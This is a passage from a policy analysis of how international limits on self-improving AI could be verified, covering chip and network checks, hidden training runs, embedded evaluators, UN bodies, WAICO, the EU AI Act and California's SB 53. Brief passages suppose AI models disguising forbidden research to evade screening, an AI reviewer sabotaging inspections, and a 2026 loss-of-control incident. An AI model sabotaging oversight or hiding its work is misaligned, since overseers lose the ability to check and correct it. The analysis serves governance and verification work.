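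The commitments could come from security features that some AI chips already have, or from new devices attached to the network. Harack and colleagues are wary of adding new features to the chips. Nobody can examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it, so each country would worry that the other had hidden something inside. A network device can be much simpler, and the two countries could make it together in an older factory.

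*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a related method that works at the link between a data centre and the outside world and does not need a processor that both sides trust. It gives inspectors raw evidence of how the operator used its chips, but they would still have to interpret that evidence. The method cannot reveal chips that the operator never declared.

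Since every method of checking has weaknesses, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six layers of checks, some on the chips, some elsewhere in the data centre and some involving staff. The layers should make cheating harder, but most apply only to sites that inspectors know about.

### Witnesses and spies

People can reveal breaches that no sensor would catch. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors the right to interview staff at the sites they visit, and an AI agreement could do the same. Governments could also reward whistleblowers. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) suggests copying the US securities regulator, which gives informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Whistleblowers in a secret state project might also need asylum for themselves and their families.

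These methods could begin almost immediately, but they are weakest against a determined government. Harack and colleagues point out that a state could keep witnesses away from the inspectors or staff a secret project with loyal people. The need for candour also conflicts with the need for secrecy. Scher suggests that a researcher's own country might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, but few researchers would accuse their government in front of one of its officials.

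Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the other country's permission by tracking chip purchases, intercepting messages and recruiting informants. Arms control treaties since SALT I have forbidden the parties to interfere with each other's means of monitoring. But a government that discovers a violation may hesitate to publish the evidence, because this could expose its source.

Satellites can find large data centres, but they quickly become less useful as sites get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a site equivalent to 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 10 MW and needs cooling towers that look out of place on such a small building. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. In one test, a program that classified satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW and missed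 all four of the smaller ones. The sample was tiny, and intelligence agencies may do better. But these estimates are for sites that nobody is trying to hide, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a hidden facility with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

### How long a hidden training run would take

A site too small for satellites to recognise could still break the draft treaty. Take 1,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP a second, and suppose again that training uses 40% of their capacity. Together they deliver

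1,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^17 FLOP per second

and reach 10^24 FLOP in

10^24 / (4 × 10^17) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds

or about 29 days. Sixteen such chips, the most that the draft treaty allows outside monitored sites, would need about five years. (The earlier figure of two years for sixteen chips assumed that they sustained the full 10^15.)

Better algorithms shorten both times. The table shows how long it would take to train a model that requires 10^24 FLOP today if the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year.

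| Start of training | FLOP needed | With 1,000 chips | With 16 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10^24 | 29 days | 5 years |
| In 1 year | 3.3 × 10^23 | 10 days | 20 months |
| In 2 years | 1.1 × 10^23 | 3 days | 7 months |
| In 3 years | 3.7 × 10^22 | 26 hours | 10 weeks |
| In 5 years | 4.1 × 10^21 | 3 hours | 1 week |

A fixed threshold therefore prevents less each year. After three years, a developer that kept to the limit of 10^24 FLOP could train a model that would take 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP today. To keep today's 10^24 FLOP model out of reach, the regulator would have to lower the limit to 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP. A cheat with sixteen chips would finish about two and a half years from now, instead of five, if it waited a year and a half for better algorithms before starting.

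Harack and colleagues think states would need five years to make data-centre rules verifiable. If algorithms kept improving at the same rate over those five years, sixteen chips could then train the model in a week.

The threefold rate may not hold. The decay also matters less to a government that cares mainly about staying ahead, because a rival with more chips benefits from the same algorithms. But it matters a great deal if a particular level of capability is dangerous regardless of who reaches it first. Chips are improving too, with the work they do per watt growing about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, a site drawing just under 10 MW could do about four times as much computation in three years as it can today.

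### Why research is harder to see than training

The draft treaty restricts research partly to keep its thresholds from becoming outdated as quickly, but research leaves less evidence than training does. Scher cites a study of the algorithms behind the large models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that about half of the innovations needed less computing power than eight H100 chips provide, or around 10^21 FLOP in total. That is a tenth of the level at which the draft treaty starts to monitor training. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of eight H100s worldwide. A researcher can also take a discovery abroad without moving any chips, since it may be only a few lines of mathematics.

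AI agents also make compliance harder to check, because designing a training method and writing a customer's accounting software can involve the same model on the same chips, with similar electricity use and network traffic. A person or another AI system has to read what the agents write to tell the two apart.

Scher suggests screening every request to an AI model and every reply for forbidden research. AI companies already screen for other kinds of misuse, so adding this category would take little technical work. Proving to a foreign government that the screening covered everything would be much harder. Users or the models themselves might disguise the research, and a small cluster outside the system could run agents without screening. Customers would also object if a foreign government could read their requests, so the system would have to report only suspected violations.

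The spread of such agents also makes it harder for governments to learn about violations from people. Scher guesses that criminalizing frontier research would reduce effort to between 1% and 10% of its former level. But a secret project that relied on AI researchers would need fewer human ones, and so have fewer potential whistleblowers. Governments could at least monitor AI systems much more closely than they could lawfully monitor people.

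Inspectors may have the best chance of catching forbidden research when somebody tries to use it. Many methods that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so anyone breaking the rules would eventually want to test their discoveries on a large cluster. Inspectors could compare the code for every training run on declared chips with a list of known methods and investigate anything new. An automated reviewer could do this without showing the code to a rival. The check would be useful against a company or a small state with few chips of its own, but a great power with a large hidden data centre could avoid it.

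### Which rules need people inside

Limits on hardware are the easiest to check without access to a company's code or records. The number of chips at a site, their speed and the time they have been running set a ceiling on how much computation the site can have done. 1,000 of the chips in the example can do at most 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP a day, whatever software they run. Checking rules about the purpose of the computation requires much more access.

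| Rule | What inspectors must find out | Access they need |
|---|---|---|
| Registration of chips | Where the chips are | Factories, shipping records and data centres |
| Limit on total training computation | How many chips worked together, and for how long | Data centres, with sensors or limits on connections |
| AI R&D compute cap | Whether each job served research or customers | The company's logs and some of its code |
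| Waiting period | When training ended, and what the new model did next | The company's logs and staff |
| Research ban | What people and AI agents are trying to discover | Code, experiments, plans and staff |

A waiting period is especially hard to check from a distance, because a company could violate it without any extra chips, just by giving a research task to the new model instead of an older one. Inspectors would also have to detect violations quickly. If they discovered after four months that a company had ignored a 90-day wait, the company would already have benefited.

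Inspectors need a different kind of access to check compliance with rules based on capability, because they have to test the models. MIRI wrote in March that AI capabilities were still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them. Tests might still give a useful warning during a halt, since inspectors would have a reason to look further if a country's models kept improving.

### What embedded evaluators add

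Embedded evaluators, whom Amodei wants in every frontier company, could check compliance with the rules in the lower half of the table. The United States has used a similar system for nuclear power since 1978, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission began to station full-time inspectors at every plant.

An evaluator with an employee's access could see when a training run ended and which model wrote a piece of code. If a log looked odd, the evaluator could ask the person responsible about it the same day. Scher also proposes that companies register their research plans in advance. An evaluator who then found an unregistered experiment would have good evidence of a violation, because the company could not easily claim to have misunderstood the rules.

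Evaluators cannot see projects outside the companies that admit them, and they may struggle, as METR did at Anthropic, to interpret what they do see. If thousands of agents are writing code, a few evaluators will have to rely on AI to review it. Scher warns that an AI reviewer might be open to manipulation or might try to sabotage the inspection.

The nuclear precedent is also limited because those inspectors work for the country where the plant is located. An international agreement would have to convince the Chinese government that American companies were complying, and the American government that Chinese companies were. If each government chose the evaluators for its own companies, their findings alone would not be enough to convince the other government.

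### Whether either country would admit foreign evaluators

The United States and China seem unlikely to admit each other's evaluators to their leading AI companies soon. A Chinese evaluator at Anthropic could learn the company's training methods and security weaknesses, and an American evaluator could learn the same about a Chinese company. Chatham House judged that China could not accept such access, and the Trump administration opposes international control of AI.

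Countries that sign an agreement might not use the inspection powers it gives them. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the other member has no right to refuse. According to Scher, no country had used this power as of June 2026.

Countries are more likely to accept foreign inspectors in data centres, because the inspectors could count chips and check cables without learning how a company trains its models. The Soviet Union and the United States accepted inspectors at more sensitive sites under the INF Treaty. Data centre inspections would be enough to check compliance with a limit on total computation at declared sites, though each country would still depend on its intelligence agencies to look for hidden ones.

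Waiting periods and research bans would need further checks. Each country could place its own evaluators inside its companies and let the other country test their findings in a neutral data centre. The companies' logs would go into the data centre, and only the answers to agreed questions would come out. The advocacy newsletter amodo argues in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* that such tools could let both countries slow down without naively trusting each other. But no such data centre exists yet, and Scher and Thiergart estimated that building one secure enough for both sides could take one to six years.

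## United Nations bodies and European Union law

A neutral data centre for checking compliance would need a host and staff that both the United States and China trusted, presumably from other countries. So far, those countries have mostly built forums and scientific panels. The European Union has gone further with its AI Act, which binds any company that sells a powerful model in Europe. The European Commission has been able to fine violators since August 2026. But most of the Act's duties apply only once a model is sold, and a company can use an unsold model to build its successor.

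### A scientific panel that makes no recommendations

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a meeting where governments discuss it. The panel has 40 members, selected from more than 2,600 candidates, according to the United Nations (2026). They serve as individuals until February 2029. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist, co-chair the panel.

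The United States demanded a recorded vote on the appointments to the UN's artificial intelligence panel and lost by 117 to 2, joined only by Paraguay. Its representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. China supported the panel but wanted it to treat help for developing countries as a core issue. The panel nevertheless has two American and two Chinese members.

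In July the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report describing a feedback loop in which AI helps to develop AI. Some forecasters expect this loop to speed up progress and make loss of control more likely. The panel also warns that reliable ways to keep control over highly autonomous systems are lacking. On one set of research engineering tasks, AI agents outperformed people on work of up to two hours but did worse than people on eight-hour tasks. The panel treats those results as a minimum because models had improved since the tests.

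The panel may inform policy but not prescribe it, and its mandate excludes military AI. It therefore cannot propose a limit on AI development or assess how much military advantage a state would gain by racing. Its findings do not need UN approval, which protects them from governments that dislike them, but no government has to act on them.

The panel published its first brief on a single topic on 21 September, about two months after the break-in at Hugging Face. This was fast for a UN body, though METR had already published its own investigation in August. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), explains that three conditions had coincided outside a laboratory: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat uncertainty as evidence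 that AI would stay controllable. It suggested that AI safety might be becoming a matter of collective security.

Salvaggio (2026) objects in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that the July report's definition of AI leaves out the people who build it, and that this omission could carry over into policy. The criticism matters for a regime on RSI because a government can regulate a company's decisions but not a technological trend. Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such a panel needs both political legitimacy and scientific credibility, and loses authority if it neglects either.

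Shared evidence could still help with one problem in the two-state game, where a government that thinks the danger is low races even if its rival is worried. A panel that both governments trusted might bring their estimates closer together. But the US government rejected the UN panel before it had published anything, so the panel's findings may have the least influence on the government for which they matter most. The panel also competes with the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts wrote with advice from nominees of over 30 countries, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

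### Meetings in Geneva and Shanghai

The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. It drew more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. The main product was a non-binding summary by the two chairs.

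In the consultations beforehand, governments were the only group to put building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). Their preference is understandable because American companies and institutions hold 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters and China holds another 15%. A government without advanced AI may fear being left behind more than losing control of a system in California. But a forum that reflects this preference will spend much of its time on access to AI and little on limiting it.

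Ten days after the Geneva meeting, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed in 2025. The founders include Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), and Brazil, Serbia and Cuba, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* reports that eight more joined soon afterwards. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November. According to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026), China was the first of the then 38 founding members to do so, and the organisation was not yet fully operational.

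WAICO's stated aims are to promote cooperation and make AI beneficial, safe and fair. They include no limit on AI development, no inspections and no penalties. China made a more practical offer at the Shanghai conference, where it promised 5,000 training places for people from developing countries, according to CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026), and published an action plan covering eight areas, from computing to security. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at the conference, presumably the other founders of WAICO. Trump and Xi had already agreed in May to hold AI talks, although some Chinese commentators claimed that these partnerships had frightened Washington into them.

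At a July meeting summarised by Tanner and colleagues, experts saw WAICO as more about appearances than clear commitments, and noted that no Western country had joined. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, sees it as part of a contest between the United States and China to set global norms for AI. The United States has its own group, Pax Silica, which aims to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. Ten members joined in June, including the EU and the Netherlands, bringing the total to 24. Kazakhstan joined both groups within a month, which suggests that smaller countries would rather deal with both powers than choose one. Neither group asks its members to slow AI development.

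### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers general-purpose models sold in the EU, wherever their developers are based. The heaviest duties fall on developers of models with "systemic risk", a category the law presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. These developers must test their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

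A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how companies can meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must show in some other way that it complies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

The code is unusually direct about self-improving AI. Signatories must assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists models that autonomously create or improve other AI as a possible cause. It also lists automating AI R&D among the capabilities that companies should consider, but sets no maximum level for any of these capabilities. Each company defines its own levels of risk and decides which are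 acceptable, though the Commission can challenge its reasoning.

The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on sale when the duties began. The EU delayed the Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring, by 16 months, but did not delay the duties on general-purpose models.

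The Commission can demand documents, test a model, and restrict or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before imposing a fine, it must send the developer its preliminary findings and hear the reply. By early December 2026 it had held these powers for only four months, so a contested case would hardly have had time to end in a fine.

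The maximum fine of three per cent of the previous year's revenue equals about 11 days of that revenue, or less than four days of current revenue if the company's revenue has since tripled. A company that expected to gain months on its rivals by breaking the rules might pay the fine. Losing the European market would hurt it more, so the power to withdraw a model is probably the stronger deterrent.

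There are also doubts about whether the EU will use its powers. Chatham House describes a European shift from safety towards competitiveness, driven by industry pressure and fear of an American backlash. France and Germany had already lobbied to weaken the Act's requirements for the most general models. The technology industry reportedly spent $175 million on lobbying in Brussels in 2025, over 50% more than four years earlier.

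### Models that never reach the market

Suppose a company finishes model A in January, uses it internally to build model B, and in July sells only B. The Commission can ask for a risk assessment of B. Model A was never on the European market, even though it may have done most of the research for B.

The Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on sale. Under one of its recitals, the explanatory clauses before a law's articles, a developer's own model should also not count as on the market if it is used for "purely internal processes", but only if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and people's rights are not affected. The Commission could argue that using model A to build model B was essential to a product. But A's developer could reply that A was a research tool, and a recital is a weak basis for regulating a laboratory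 in another country.

The code narrows the gap for models that a company intends to sell, because signatories must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, including during development. It does little about models that a company never plans to sell. Most of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed expected companies to keep more of their best research systems in-house, which would put more of the work on RSI outside the Act.

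California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, directly covers developers' internal use of their models. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, whether or not they sell the model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send the state a summary of their assessments of these risks, normally every three months.

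| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the main duties | Selling the model in the EU | Training the model |
| Internal use | Covered mainly for models that the company sells or plans to sell | Covered by published plans and regular summaries to the state |
| Largest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |
| Power to withdraw a model | Yes, from the EU market | None in the law |

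SB 53 has the better trigger but much weaker penalties. A company with annual revenue of $47 billion, the rate the UN panel gives for Anthropic, takes in the maximum fine of $1 million in about 11 minutes. The law also requires companies to describe and manage their risks but does not limit how far they may automate research. Quarterly summaries may suit today's pace of development, but if each generation of AI took ten days, nine generations could pass between summaries.

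SB 53 may not remain in force either, because the draft federal bill by Obernolte and Trahan would suspend state laws of this kind for three years. While SB 53 is in force, California has one advantage over the European Union, because several of the leading companies are based in the state and its officials can investigate them there.

The EU could combine the two approaches by requiring any company that sells models in Europe to report on its internal models too, and by taking the company's products off the European market if it refused. The Commission could impose this condition without inspecting a laboratory in San Francisco, but it would need some way to check the reports. Evaluators embedded in the company could do this, if the company admitted them. The EU would probably have to amend the Act, and its recent decisions to delay other parts of the law suggest it would be reluctant to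 do so.

### What middle powers can offer or withhold

Access to a large market is the most obvious source of leverage, but its strength depends on how much a company would give up to keep that access. For example, a company that earns a fifth of its revenue in Europe would accept a European rule that cost it a tenth of its worldwide revenue, but would leave if the rule cost it a quarter. A company that expects automated research to give it a decisive lead would expect to lose a great deal from a strict limit. The threat of losing access would therefore work better for reporting duties than for the limits that matter most.

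Europe would also lose access to the models. In June, Anthropic withdrew Fable and Mythos because of an American order, and customers everywhere lost access even though their own governments had no part in the order. Many members of Pax Silica have since sought assurances that they will keep access to American models, according to Tanner and colleagues. Chatham House finds that anxiety about access has made middle powers less willing to support strict rules.

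Some of them also control parts of the supply chain that the leading powers cannot quickly replace. The UN panel lists ASML in the Netherlands and TSMC in Taiwan among the companies with at least 80% of the world market for their stage of production. In principle, the Dutch government could block exports of ASML's most advanced machines to any country that did not accept limits on RSI. Chipmakers also depend on ASML to maintain the machines they already have, so withdrawing service would affect them sooner than stopping sales.

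Governments have used this leverage mainly against China, under American pressure. According to Asia Times, the ban on selling ASML's most advanced machines to China dates from 2019. Using the same leverage against the United States would be much harder, since the Netherlands and Taiwan rely on American military protection and ASML's machines contain American parts. Cutting off the chip supply would also leave existing chips running, and those may be enough for several more generations of AI. These countries therefore have a better chance of using the chip supply to help enforce an agreement between Washington and Beijing than of using it to make them reach one.

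Supplying inspectors would be a more modest role, but a less confrontational one. The United States and China are unlikely to admit each other's inspectors, but both might accept some from a third country, especially in a neutral data centre. Singapore has started some of the technical groundwork. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) covers research on controlling highly capable AI, and a companion report sets out ten principles for managing agents, including that they can be audited and interrupted.

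Few countries could supply such inspectors today. The UN panel finds that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. Countries could train inspectors together, but the trainees would need access to the models, which only the companies and their home governments can grant. Governments might also distrust inspectors from certain countries. China might see a Dutch inspector as an American ally, and the United States might object to one from a founding member of WAICO.

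### Legitimacy and dilution

Supporters of broad membership argue that everyone bears the risks of AI, so everyone should have a say in the rules. The UN panel cites a finding that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the main discussions on AI governance. Spain's representative told the General Assembly that AI requires frameworks "that no State can build by itself". UN Secretary-General António Guterres argued that governments and the public lose influence over AI as it develops without common rules (United Nations, 2026).

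There is also a practical argument for involving other governments. If the United States and China agreed on a limit, they would need other countries to register chips, report smuggling and refuse to host secret data centres. Governments may enforce the rules more willingly if they helped to write them. They may also be more likely to trust a finding of cheating if their own scientists took part in the investigation.

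The usual reply is that large groups produce slow and weak agreements. Chatham House warns that the UN's search for consensus tends to reduce a text to the lowest common denominator. A simple calculation shows how quickly consensus becomes difficult. Suppose each country has a 95% chance of accepting a strict rule, independently of the others. The chance that all of them accept it is

0.95^n

for *n* countries. That is about 77% for 5 countries, 23% for 29, the number that first signed the WAICO agreement, and 0.005% for all 193 members of the UN. Real governments influence one another, and those without frontier developers would give up less, so the calculation exaggerates the problem. It still shows why negotiators in a large group have reason to ask for less.

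Majority voting allowed the General Assembly to appoint the panel by 117 votes to 2, despite American opposition. The Assembly could not have imposed a limit on American companies in the same way, because its resolutions on such matters do not bind states. Since most work on RSI takes place in the United States, a large majority in the Assembly can do little to restrict it without American support.

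The United States and China could instead agree on limits first and then invite others to join, offering access to AI in return for help with enforcement. That would be quicker, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty rests on a similar exchange. Its members without nuclear weapons have complained for decades that the nuclear powers have not kept their side of the bargain, particularly on disarmament. Countries asked to join an AI agreement would remember this and would probably want their benefits written into the text.

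The UN's Global Dialogue may not last long enough to help govern self-improving AI. It will meet again in New York in May 2027, but the General Assembly has not yet mandated any meetings after that.
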